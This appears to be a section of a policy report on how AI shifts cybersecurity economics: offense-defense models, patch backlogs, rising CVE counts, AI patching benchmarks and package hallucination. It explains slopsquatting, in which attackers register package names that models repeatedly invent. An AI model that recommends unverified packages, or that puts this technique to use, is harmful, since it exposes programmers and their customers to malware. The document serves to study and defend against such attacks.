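*Core Collapse* (2026), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, describes a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs". An attack path works only if every step on it works, but an attacker needs only one working path. Small improvements in attackers' tools can therefore greatly raise the chance of a breach. In a hypothetical network with 1,000 separate paths of four steps each, an attacker with a 10% chance of success at each step has a one in 10,000 chance on any given path and about a 10% chance of a breach overall. Doubling the chance at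 each step to 20% raises the chance of a breach to about 80%.

The same arithmetic lets a defender gain a lot by making every step somewhat harder. Real attack paths also share steps. Many pass through the same login system, for example, so a company that protects it well can close many paths at once.

### Searching until the flaws run out

The example of Paddy and Brian suggested that more searching by both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, gave that pattern a general form. They count zero-days, meaning flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. If a system has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender D, both at random, the expected number is:

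zero-days = A × (N − D) ÷ N

Neither side can find more flaws than a system contains. Suppose a system has ten flaws and both sides search equally hard. When each has found one flaw, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 zero-days (flaws the defender hasn't found), because the two have probably found different ones. The expected number rises to 2.5 when each has found five, then falls to 0.9 when each has found nine and to zero when the defender has found all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the early stage gap exploitation and the late stage defensive saturation.

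Under the formula, an attacker who searches ten times as hard as the defender has found all ten flaws by the time the defender has found one, so nine of them are zero-days. Further spending by the attacker then adds nothing, because the number of zero-days depends only on how many flaws the defender has left to find. A much richer attacker therefore makes the dangerous period far worse, but no zero-days remain once the defender has found every flaw.

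The argument depends on the defender being able to reach saturation. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence, by contrast, can do this. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors because they would get in one another's way. If both sides double their missiles, twice as many get through, and there is no point at which further increases start to favour the defender.

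Software resembles the first case only if its flaws run out. The formula and the example of Paddy and Brian both assume that nobody adds new ones. To win in the long run, defenders must find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) lists several sources of new flaws, including new features, suppliers' updates and even repairs to old flaws.

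The formula also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, so a defender's repairs seldom remove the flaws an attacker has found. The evidence from before AI fits this assumption. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers were unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders found, and Garfinkel and Dafoe judged that the best later data supported him, though not conclusively. If both sides use the same AI models, however, they may well find the same flaws, which the defender can then repair. This might offset the attacker's early advantage, so Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous.

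Many organisations don't search for flaws at all. If D is zero, the formula reduces to A, and every flaw the attacker finds is a zero-day. Murphy and Stone call such firms "trailing-edge organizations" and cite a UK government survey in which only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. They think this neglect may have been a reasonable risk, because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheap attacks remove that protection before these firms have begun to invest in security. The firms benefit somewhat from large software vendors' searches, but many also run software of their own that no vendor will check.

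A defender may not need to find every flaw if it can make attacks unprofitable. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses a game in which the defender invests first and the attacker responds. Both search for a flaw, and an attacker who finds it first has access until the defender ends the break-in. The attacker gives up when:

defender's search speed × speed of ending a break-in > value of access per day × attacker's finds per unit of effort ÷ cost of that effort

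If AI makes the attacker's effort ten times cheaper, the right side grows tenfold and the defender has to raise the left side to match, for example by both searching and responding about 3.2 times as fast. A defender whose left side reaches a quarter of the right faces a 50% chance of a break-in, and one that reaches 81% faces a 10% chance. Matching the right side is still much easier than finding every flaw, and noticing intruders quickly counts toward it.

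### When attackers study the defence

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, a defence stays equally effective over time, but real attackers study it and adapt. If a company is good at detecting intrusions, they work on evasion, and if it is good at sorting alerts, they flood it with alerts. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models this mathematically. The discount is the share of a defence's effectiveness that attackers wear away.

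In the model, attackers' AI strengthens attacks whatever the defender does, and it also weakens existing defences. The second effect grows with the defender's spending, because there is more defence to weaken. A company that buys better AI defences is therefore safer, but it also gives attackers more reason to invest in AI. Under the model's conditions, this escalation eventually settles at the same point wherever it starts, and a defender who invests late loses more along the way.

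How good that point is for the defender depends on the arms race ratio, which compares what an extra unit of AI does for each side. Above 1, the attacker gets more from it. Before either side has invested, and if the defender has a fixed capacity for handling warnings, such as one team of analysts, the ratio is:

R = (α × N) ÷ (δ × s × (1 + γ × (N − 1)))

Here α is how much AI helps the attacker at first, and δ is how much it helps the defender. N is now the number of attack surfaces, the separate places where someone could break in, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. The defender's capacity to process warnings is s. Gamma (γ) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a warning on one surface helps on the others. For example, an unusual login and a burst of file copying might each look harmless alone but together suggest a thief.

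Suppose that on a single surface the defender gets twice as much from AI as the attacker, so that R is 0.5. The formula then gives:

| Attack surfaces | No sharing of warnings (γ = 0) | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | Full sharing (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Without sharing, the defender's advantage disappears as the number of surfaces grows, because the analysts' attention is spread too thin. With full sharing, the number of surfaces doesn't matter. Partial sharing also helps a great deal. In this example, the ratio never rises above 5 at γ = 0.1, however many surfaces there are.

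Sharing can also change what attackers do. A campaign across many surfaces leaves more clues, so attackers may switch to simpler and weaker attacks when a defender can connect those clues. Bono expects spies and others with a lot at stake to make this switch and keep attacking.

These results concern systems inside one organisation. Detecting a pattern that appears only across many companies requires data from all of them, but a company that contributes its data bears the cost while everyone else gets most of the benefit. Bono argues that companies will therefore share too little. They will also spend too much on private defences, because part of what each one buys is the diversion of attackers to other companies. This argument comes from standard economics, and the model does not prove it. The model also leaves out the cost of connecting systems, and nobody has measured its quantities in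 real companies. It has another gap where this report's dental practice is most exposed. When attackers compromise a supplier, shared warnings can't stop the initial spread to customers and can only help them notice what the attackers do next.

### Can defenders afford to search everything?

Experts surveyed for *Frontier AI’s Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) generally expected AI to keep helping attackers more than defenders, with the gap narrowing over time. Chad Heitzenrater was more hopeful in a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, *The Winning Economics of Cybersecurity in an Age of Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that AI may reduce attackers' advantage under the right conditions. Bono presents the arms race model as a formal version of that idea, in which defenders do better when attackers can do little to wear defences down and when warnings spread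 effectively between systems.

The National Academies forecast that defenders will gain later, but only if investment and coordination last. They also consider whether restricting access to the best models would help. In the break-even formulas, this would raise the attacker's cost without changing the defender's. But they expect any such gap to be temporary, because the technology spreads quickly around the world.

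*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the opposing argument. Traditional security software costs almost nothing to run, so a company can use it on every machine it owns. The best AI models cost money each time they are used, and they often do better when they run for longer. A defender's bill therefore grows with the number of systems to protect, while an attacker can spend heavily on a few chosen targets. Like defence by human experts, defence by AI would then be too expensive to use everywhere.

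Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 1,000 programs and that a thorough search of each with the best model costs $2,000. Checking them all costs $2 million, while an attacker can check five for $10,000. If the full search would cut the yearly chance of a $5 million break-in by ten percentage points, it is worth $500,000 to the company, so the company won't spend $2 million on it.

CNAS concedes that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen at least tenfold a year. A tenfold drop would cut the company's bill to $200,000, making the search worth buying. It would also cut the attacker's bill to $1,000, so the company would still spend 200 times as much. But the company should decide whether to search by comparing its bill with its own expected loss, and the attacker's costs matter only because they affect how likely an attack is.

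CNAS's stronger argument is that attackers will move to newer models. By the time the company can afford its search, a newer model may find flaws that the older, cheaper one missed, again at $2,000 per program. How much this matters depends on how many flaws are left. CNAS considers the supply of flaws in complex software effectively inexhaustible, at least with current ways of writing it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, N would then always be far larger than D, so defenders would never reach the turning point. But if a particular program's flaws do run out, each new model finds fewer, and defenders can eventually make do with cheaper models.

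The search of OpenBSD earlier in 2026 offers some evidence for each view. It found a 27-year-old flaw, which suggests that better models keep finding what earlier searches missed, but most software companies could afford the whole search. A test of the two views would be whether next year's model finds as many flaws in the repaired code.

CNAS thinks AI currently helps defenders slightly more than attackers. It gives more space to the case that AI could favour attackers because such a shift would be so damaging, not because the evidence for it is stronger. It also notes that defenders can pool what they know about threats, while attackers usually have to work in secret.

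Full coverage will probably be much harder for some defenders to afford than for others. A vendor with ten million customers pays for one search that protects all of them, so even an expensive model costs little per customer. A firm that writes software for its own use has to pay for the whole search itself, and such software no longer needs many users to be worth attacking. The firm also has to pay its staff to repair the flaws.

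## The cost of repair when AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

Finding a software flaw doesn't protect anyone by itself. Someone still has to confirm the flaw, write a repair (a patch), publish it and install it on every machine that runs the software. AI has made finding flaws far cheaper than these later steps.

Suppose a researcher with an AI model spends a few dollars to find a flaw in the open-source package that reads scanned forms for the dental appointment software. The researcher reports it privately to the package's two volunteer maintainers, who have to reproduce the problem and decide how serious it is, a job known as triage. Then they write a patch, check that the package still reads ordinary forms, and release a new version through the registry. The appointment company has to notice the new version, build it into its product and test the result. If the company runs the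 software on its own servers, one installation protects every customer. If each practice runs its own copy, 2,000 practices have to install the update, which takes 1,000 hours in total at half an hour each.

| Step | Who pays | What AI has changed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The finder, or whoever sponsors the search | Much cheaper |
| Report | The finder | Cheaper to write, whether true or false |
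| Triage | The maintainer | More work, because more reports arrive |
| Patch | The maintainer | Drafts are cheaper, but checking them still takes people |
| Release | The maintainer and the registry | Little, though attackers can now study a patch faster |
| Installation | Every deployer and user | Little |

People who find a flaw usually give maintainers time to patch it before publishing it, and 90 days has been a common limit. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's own limit from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest. This makes sense if attackers with similar models will soon find the same flaws. But maintainers have to do the same work in a third to half of the time, and that burden falls on them rather than on Anthropic.

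### Twice as many recorded flaws

Most publicly known flaws get a number in a shared catalogue, the CVE list. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), one tracker had counted 97,664 new entries for 2026 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck's count had passed 100,000 the day before. The pace also increased during the year. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, counted 57,883 entries in the first eight months, so roughly 40,000 must have arrived in the next eleven weeks.

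A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to searching with AI. Some of it is a change in paperwork, since more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, as Zero Day Clock points out. Even so, software makers' workload has grown sharply. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports, citing Cisco's security research unit Talos, that Microsoft's monthly updates fixed about 100 flaws on average before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October.

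Attackers exploit few of these flaws. Of the 1,415 that Microsoft fixed in October, Talos knew of one that attackers had already exploited. VulnCheck puts the exploited share of all recorded flaws at about 1.4% and says it has held steady. If so, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled along with the total, from about 670 of 48,150 to 1,400 of 100,000.

Talos's figures suggest a smaller rise. It found that recorded flaws rose 105% over a year while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose only 37%, which would mean the exploited share fell by about a third. The two firms use different lists, and each list includes only attacks that somebody noticed. Zero Day Clock does not calculate the exploited share because wider access to CVE numbers inflates the total number of recorded flaws without changing the number exploited.

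A low share helps defenders only if they can tell which flaws matter. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) argues that severity scores are a poor guide without data on exploitation, on which machines are exposed and on what the business would lose. Gathering that information takes work, and AI has made part of it less reliable. Defenders often treat published exploit code as a sign that a flaw is urgent, but *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake AI-written exploits now commonly appear for high-profile flaws. VulnCheck's staff had to review more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August, and the most common reason for rejecting a code repository was that it contained no exploit.

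### The maintainers' queue

A false vulnerability report takes almost no effort to send, but the maintainer has to investigate it as if it were true. curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026 for this reason. Daniel Stenberg, the project's leader, said he wanted to remove the incentive to send badly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them.

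Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupied three or four members of curl's small security team for between half an hour and three hours apiece, and that only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. At that rate, the team checked 20 reports, taking 30 to 240 person-hours, for each real flaw. Curl's bounty programme paid a little over $100,000 in total for 87 flaws, or about $1,150 each. If the team's time is worth $50 an hour, even the low estimate of the checking costs $1,500, more than the average bounty. AI was responsible for only part of this, since Stenberg classed only about a fifth of the reports as AI slop.

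Better tools produce better reports. Of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner for open-source code, curl's team decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). If the other 15 were all genuine, the team reviewed just over two reports per real flaw, down from 20, which would cut the time spent on each flaw about ninefold. The total time falls only if the number of real flaws reported grows less than ninefold, and AI is good at increasing that number.

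Anthropic's own records show where the work piles up. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected firms and open-source projects its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports some flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the position on 2 November:

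| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the model had flagged | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Marked as disclosed to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Candidate flaws first wait for outside review, before any maintainer hears of them. Reviewers had checked 5,008 candidates by 26 August and got through about 20 a day from then until 2 November. At that rate, they would need more than four years to clear the 31,590 still waiting, even if the model flagged nothing new.

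The second queue consists of flaws waiting for maintainers to fix them. The ledger listed 202 fixes in early September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Over the next two months, Anthropic reported more than 2,700 further flaws to maintainers, and the number marked fixed rose by 15.

VulnCheck concludes that the programme is overwhelming maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) accepts part of that criticism but objects that the public can see only the open-source half of the programme. Flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products don't appear in the ledger. The ledger may also lag behind the repairs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 confirmed patches by the end of November, nearly three times the figure of four weeks earlier, either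 because maintainers sped up or because someone caught up on the records. On the newer figure, one in eight of the flaws reported across 680 projects has a patch. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and competes with the programme for attention, but its figures come from Anthropic.

### A patch that breaks nothing else

AI can also write patches, and under good conditions it does so cheaply. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, that ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems to find and patch, without human help, flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source programs. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. At that price, writing a patch costs much less than a day of an engineer's time.

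Those results came from programs where the organisers knew what the flaws were and had ways to test the repairs. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, based on 541 real thefts from smart contracts. AI agents had to find, exploit or patch the flaw on a copy of the blockchain as it stood just before each theft. The best overall combination, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its Codex coding tool, scored 37.5% on finding flaws, 43.7% on exploiting them and 23.4% on patching them.

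The gap is striking because the patching agents had more help. The researchers told both the exploiting and patching agents which function was flawed and what kind of flaw it was, but only the patching agents could study a record of the original attack. The scores are not fully comparable, though. An exploit earned partial credit for taking part of the money the real thief took, while a patch either passed or failed, and the 200 exploit cases differed from the 94 patch cases.

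A patch passed if it stopped the original attack and still allowed legitimate transactions from the contract's history. GPT-5.5 stopped the attack in 45 of the 94 cases, but in 23 of those 45 its patch also blocked legitimate transactions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped the attack in 93 cases but kept the contract working in only one.

An attempt at either job cost about the same, $2.39 for an exploit and $2.31 for a patch. Dividing the patch cost by the success rate gives about $10 per working patch, which is still cheap. The difficulty is knowing which quarter of the patches to trust, not paying for the model, and outside a benchmark nobody supplies a list of past transactions to check them against. Some software can't be patched at all. Only 153 of the 541 robbed contracts were built so that the owner could replace the code later.

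### Who gets the blame

Defending a working organisation also involves a difficulty that no benchmark includes. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer there, starts from a maxim of the security researcher Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems ..."

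Martin (2026) argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an attacker's tool gets a clear signal of success, because the exploit either works or doesn't. Automated systems do well when they can try repeatedly against a clear signal, which defenders often lack. A failed attack also has few consequences for the attacker, whereas defenders act on the systems they are trying to protect, and a bad patch can cut off remote staff or stop a business from trading. Because the damage could be great and success is hard to measure, Chismon thinks a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He adds that some directors would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same, except that they can't reprimand the attacker.

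Fear of blame can delay security updates, as these invented figures illustrate. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of breaking something that costs $50,000 to fix, so installing it untested costs $500 on average, and two weeks of testing would remove that risk. If a break-in would cost $1 million, installing the update immediately is worthwhile only when the chance of an attack through that flaw during those two weeks is above 0.05%. Waiting was usually sensible when attackers needed a month or more to turn a published patch into an exploit, but an attacker who needs only days can raise the risk above that threshold. If the manager who approves updates weighs a dollar lost to an outage they caused ten times as heavily as a dollar lost to a break-in, they will wait unless the chance of attack is above 0.5%, leaving the company exposed for longer than its interests justify.

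Chismon's argument is strongest for changes to a live system and weaker for the earlier steps. When a patch is written offline, tests can give an automated tool the clear signal it needs. Large software makers have used AI to repair flaws quickly; RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* cites 271 flaws that Mythos helped find in the Firefox browser alone. Browsers also update themselves, so most users never have to decide whether to install a patch, and the vendor settles the politics of that decision once for millions of people.

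The obstacle also shrinks if a mistake is easy to undo. The NCSC advises defenders to judge an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, and to begin with low-risk work such as summarising threat reports. It is building an AI defence system called Cyber Shield, but Chismon says that making autonomous defensive actions safe is still an unsolved problem. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is more hopeful about the long term. It predicts that AI will transform defence if governments and companies coordinate, but concedes that the strongest results so far come from controlled or pilot settings and that attackers may outpace defenders' older procedures in the meantime.

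### Old systems and few staff

Organisations with old software and small IT teams gain least from AI searches for flaws, because the results are only useful to those who can act on them. A hospital with a scheduling system from 2009 may learn that the system has forty flaws and have nobody to fix them, because the vendor has closed or no longer supports that version. Replacing the system costs far more than searching it for flaws.

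The "trailing-edge" firms that Murphy and Stone describe are in this position. The people in charge see the cost of updating every month, but may see the cost of not updating only once. In a UK government survey cited in the paper, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks of release. Murphy and Stone also note that companies tend to raise security spending sharply after a successful attack.

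Bundling helps a little. A firm that installs Microsoft's October update repairs its share of 1,415 flaws at one go, so its work doesn't rise fourteenfold when the number of patches does. Smaller products don't come bundled, and the firm has to follow each one separately. CSIS singles out small businesses, local water and power utilities and open-source projects as the groups that need outside money and expertise. (Who should provide that money is a question for later.)

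Official advice on patching is moving further from what many organisations can do. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC told IT teams on 1 December to patch within hours, after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute. Two-thirds of British businesses had no policy of patching within a fortnight.

### Two races

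PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October 2026. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before the fixes were in place. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, 2026) recounts that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

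By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026). Defenders seem to have stayed ahead of attackers, at least for the first week. They had unusual advantages, since the whole industry was watching and large site owners could afford to turn visitors away while they patched. The site owners' lost traffic was also a cost of the flaws, but counts of attacks don't include it.

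OpenEMR is a free program for patient records and practice management that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes the attacks that followed after VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in the program on 8 November. VulnCheck set up vulnerable decoys in seven countries, and the first attacks arrived the next day. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from only 12 internet addresses. Attackers stole database passwords and installed programs that would let them return.

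A clinic can't easily turn its patients away for a week, and few clinics would have heard of the flaws by the next morning. Decoys can't show how many real clinics were broken into, and 12 addresses may mean only a handful of attackers. But the decoys do show that the figures are incomplete. When Baines wrote, in December, none of the OpenEMR flaws was on the US government's list of exploited flaws, whose slow growth had reassured Talos.

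### Did attacks rise?

If repair is the bottleneck, attacks should have increased as flaws piled up, but for most of 2026 there was no sign of an increase. Martin noted in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that at the start of November officials were still predicting the rise and experts had not yet seen it.

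Three weeks later the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools, designed for testing a client's defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The tools worked fast, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that this might not last.

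According to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is an increase from fewer than seven reports a day to about 52.

Both reports are consistent with the idea that AI has made attacks cheaper, but neither establishes it. The NCSC described a rise in AI-assisted attacks but gave no figures, and some of those attacks may have replaced ones that the same people would otherwise have made by hand. Noisy tools are easy to identify, so investigators will count attacks that use them more reliably than attacks in which a careful attacker used AI only to write the exploit. Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI, but breach reports seldom record what software the thief used. One break-in at a shared supplier can also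 produce reports from many of its customers.

The link to slow repair is weaker still. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses attackers were using was new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Its examples were a forgotten key and an unprotected connection between programs, which an attacker can now find in minutes. Fixing either one takes no CVE number or maintainer's patch. So the autumn's attacks may owe little to the tens of thousands of flaws awaiting repair, and more to how easily attackers can now check many systems for weaknesses. Counting break-ins by how the attacker got in would help to separate the two explanations.

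## Software packages that AI models invent

In the dental example, an AI coding tool chose a package to read scanned forms and installed it from a registry. Sometimes the package a model recommends does not exist, an error called package hallucination. Usually the installation fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But PyPI and npm, the main registries for the programming languages Python and JavaScript, let anyone with an email address publish a package for free, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload. An attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name, a technique called slopsquatting, so that the next programmer who follows the same advice installs that code.

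Invented packages are the clearest externality that AI has added to software security. The provider's model makes up the package name and the registry lets an attacker register it for free, but the programmer who installs the package and customers such as the dental practice bear the loss.

### Why a predictable error is worth more than a typo

Attackers were registering misspelled package names long before AI wrote code. An attacker's gain from such a name depends on how many people arrive at it, what share of them install the package, and what each installation is worth to the attacker. Each misspelling tends to attract few people because programmers make different typing mistakes. If 1,000 programmers each mistype a name and their mistakes spread evenly over 500 misspellings, an attacker who registers one misspelling catches two people. If all 1,000 had instead asked an AI model and received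 the same invented name, one registration could catch all of them.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested how often models repeat an invented package name. They took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. An attacker can run the same test and keep only the names that recur. Programmers word their questions differently, so they would probably see less repetition.

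Invented names also get around a defence against misspellings. In *npx Confusion* (2026), the security researcher Charlie Eriksen reports trying to register a number of missing names on npm, which refused some as too similar to existing packages. That check doesn't stop a name that resembles no existing package. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names that Spracklen and colleagues examined were within two characters of a real one, and nearly half differed by six or more. Attackers can't guess names like these from a list of popular packages, though, so they have to query the models to find them.

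### Invention rates in 2024 and 2026

The usual baseline is a study that Spracklen and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They gave 16 models about 19,000 programming questions for each language. Half came from the question site Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. They then collected the packages that each model told its user to install or listed as necessary, and compared them with the registries' lists from January 2024. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% named a package that did not exist. The average was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open-source ones. The models invented 205,474 different names, and 81% of those names were unique to the model that invented them.

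Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. In November, Churilov checked every suspicious package name against the live registries, using two separate sources for each registry, and repeated the whole check at least 12 hours later. A name counted as missing only if all the checks agreed. A package created after the model recommended it still counted as invented.

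| Model | Invented share of all packages named | Python only | JavaScript only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% |

These rates are about the same as those of commercial models in 2024, when the lowest was GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%. The open-weight model, DeepSeek, no longer does worse than the others. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package name.

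These rates may be too low, because the questions have been public since January 2025 and the newer models may have seen them in training, and because Churilov's method misses some ways of writing an installation command. On the other hand, the models answered without tools, and a coding agent that searches the registry first may invent far fewer names. AI companies have also released stronger models since.

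The overlap between models is the most useful finding for an attacker. All five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These names are under 5% of the 2,282 different names the models invented, but they account for 42% of the times the models recommended a package that did not exist. An attacker who registers one of them can reach customers of four AI companies at once. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same mistakes from the same tutorials and forum posts. If so, no single provider can remove the mistakes by retraining its own model.

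Four of the 104 names belong to a section of npm that an organisation already controls, so outsiders cannot register them. When Churilov sent an earlier version of the list to the registries' defenders, PyPI's security team found that outsiders could register 41 of the Python names under its existing rules, and the security firm Socket found 12 open npm names. Churilov's sweep cost about $1,160 in model fees, or 51 cents per invented name and about $22 for each of the 53 shared names that outsiders could take.

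### Why the earlier counts were too high

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and 127 shared names. Those figures still circulate, for example in the programme of an October 2026 conference by OpenSSF (2026). Every model's rate is about a fifth lower in the November version.

Most of the correction concerns Python packages that have two names. A programmer installs a popular image-processing package as "opencv-python" but writes "import cv2" to use it. The earlier versions counted names like "cv2" as inventions, although the code was correct. They also used package lists from 2025, so they counted packages that appeared between the list and the test as invented. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the correction reduced the count of invented recommendations from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 belonged to packages that already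 existed, and 44 were names that no registry would accept. The other 12 were spelling variants or cases that the checks could not settle.

Classification errors can substantially distort measured rates of package hallucination. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them very small. Counting modules that come with Python as invented packages would have raised that rate to 32.3%.

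### Small models on people's own computers

Many programmers run smaller models on their own machines. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) wrote 300 Python requests and gave them to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, passing its failures to a larger Llama. Their detector flagged 179 of the 823 packages the models named (21.7%) as invented. This rate equals the 2024 average for open-source models, but the two aren't directly comparable because Raj and Sahu designed 105 of the requests to tempt the model into inventing a package. The model almost never failed on routine work such as data processing, but it failed up to 73% of the time on the most tempting requests.

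About half of the flagged names were missing from PyPI. The other half existed, but their registry pages looked suspicious, for instance because they linked to no source code. Raj and Sahu conclude that only checking whether a name exists would miss half the problem. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because 50 of the 90 flags on existing packages fell on three names, "pil", "faiss" and "tabula". Programmers correctly use all three names in code to import packages that they install under other names, so many of the flags may repeat the mistake that Churilov corrected. Anyone who typed one of those names into an installation command would still get the wrong package.

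The larger Llama failed on 71 of the 85 requests it took over, often by inventing the same packages as the smaller one. Using a second model from the same family therefore gives little protection.

### Do attackers take the names?

On 30 April 2026, a day after confidentially sending the list of shared names to PyPI and Socket, Churilov accidentally published it, and it stayed public until November. The mistake gave Churilov a way to test whether attackers collect such lists. If they do, they should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished names.

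Publishing the invented names did not appear to make outsiders more likely to register them. The main test compared the published names with names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matched for length and for how often they came up. Outsiders registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 others. With 95% confidence, publication raised the registration rate by no more than 2.5 percentage points. Few attackers may have known about the list, though, since the archived copy had only 20 downloads.

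People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) within about six months. One package carried malware, which npm removed. Another was empty, and a third was a placeholder whose publisher said it reserved the name. Churilov did not inspect the other 22.

The models also recommended at least 23 package names that had hosted malware in the past. npm has replaced 13 of those packages with placeholders so that nobody else can publish under their names, and PyPI has removed the other ten. Models therefore go on recommending names after a registry has found malware under them. This doesn't establish that the attackers chose the names because models suggested them, since someone registering misspellings could have picked the same ones.

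An invented name costs 51 cents to find and nothing to register, yet 99% of them were still unclaimed after half a year. Most may bring in too few victims to be worth the trouble, or attackers may have even cheaper sources of names. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) describes 846 malicious packages that one campaign spread over many automatically created accounts. According to Compare the Cloud's *Sonatype Identifies 846-Package npm Campaign Using Automated Account Creation*, the attackers built the names by recombining pieces of real ones, which requires no AI model.

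### Recorded harm and demonstrated possibility

Researchers have shown that people and agents install packages whose names AI models invented. The security firm Aikido describes a test in which the researcher Bar Lanyado registered one such name, "huggingface-cli", with a harmless package. The package was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba had copied the faulty installation command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

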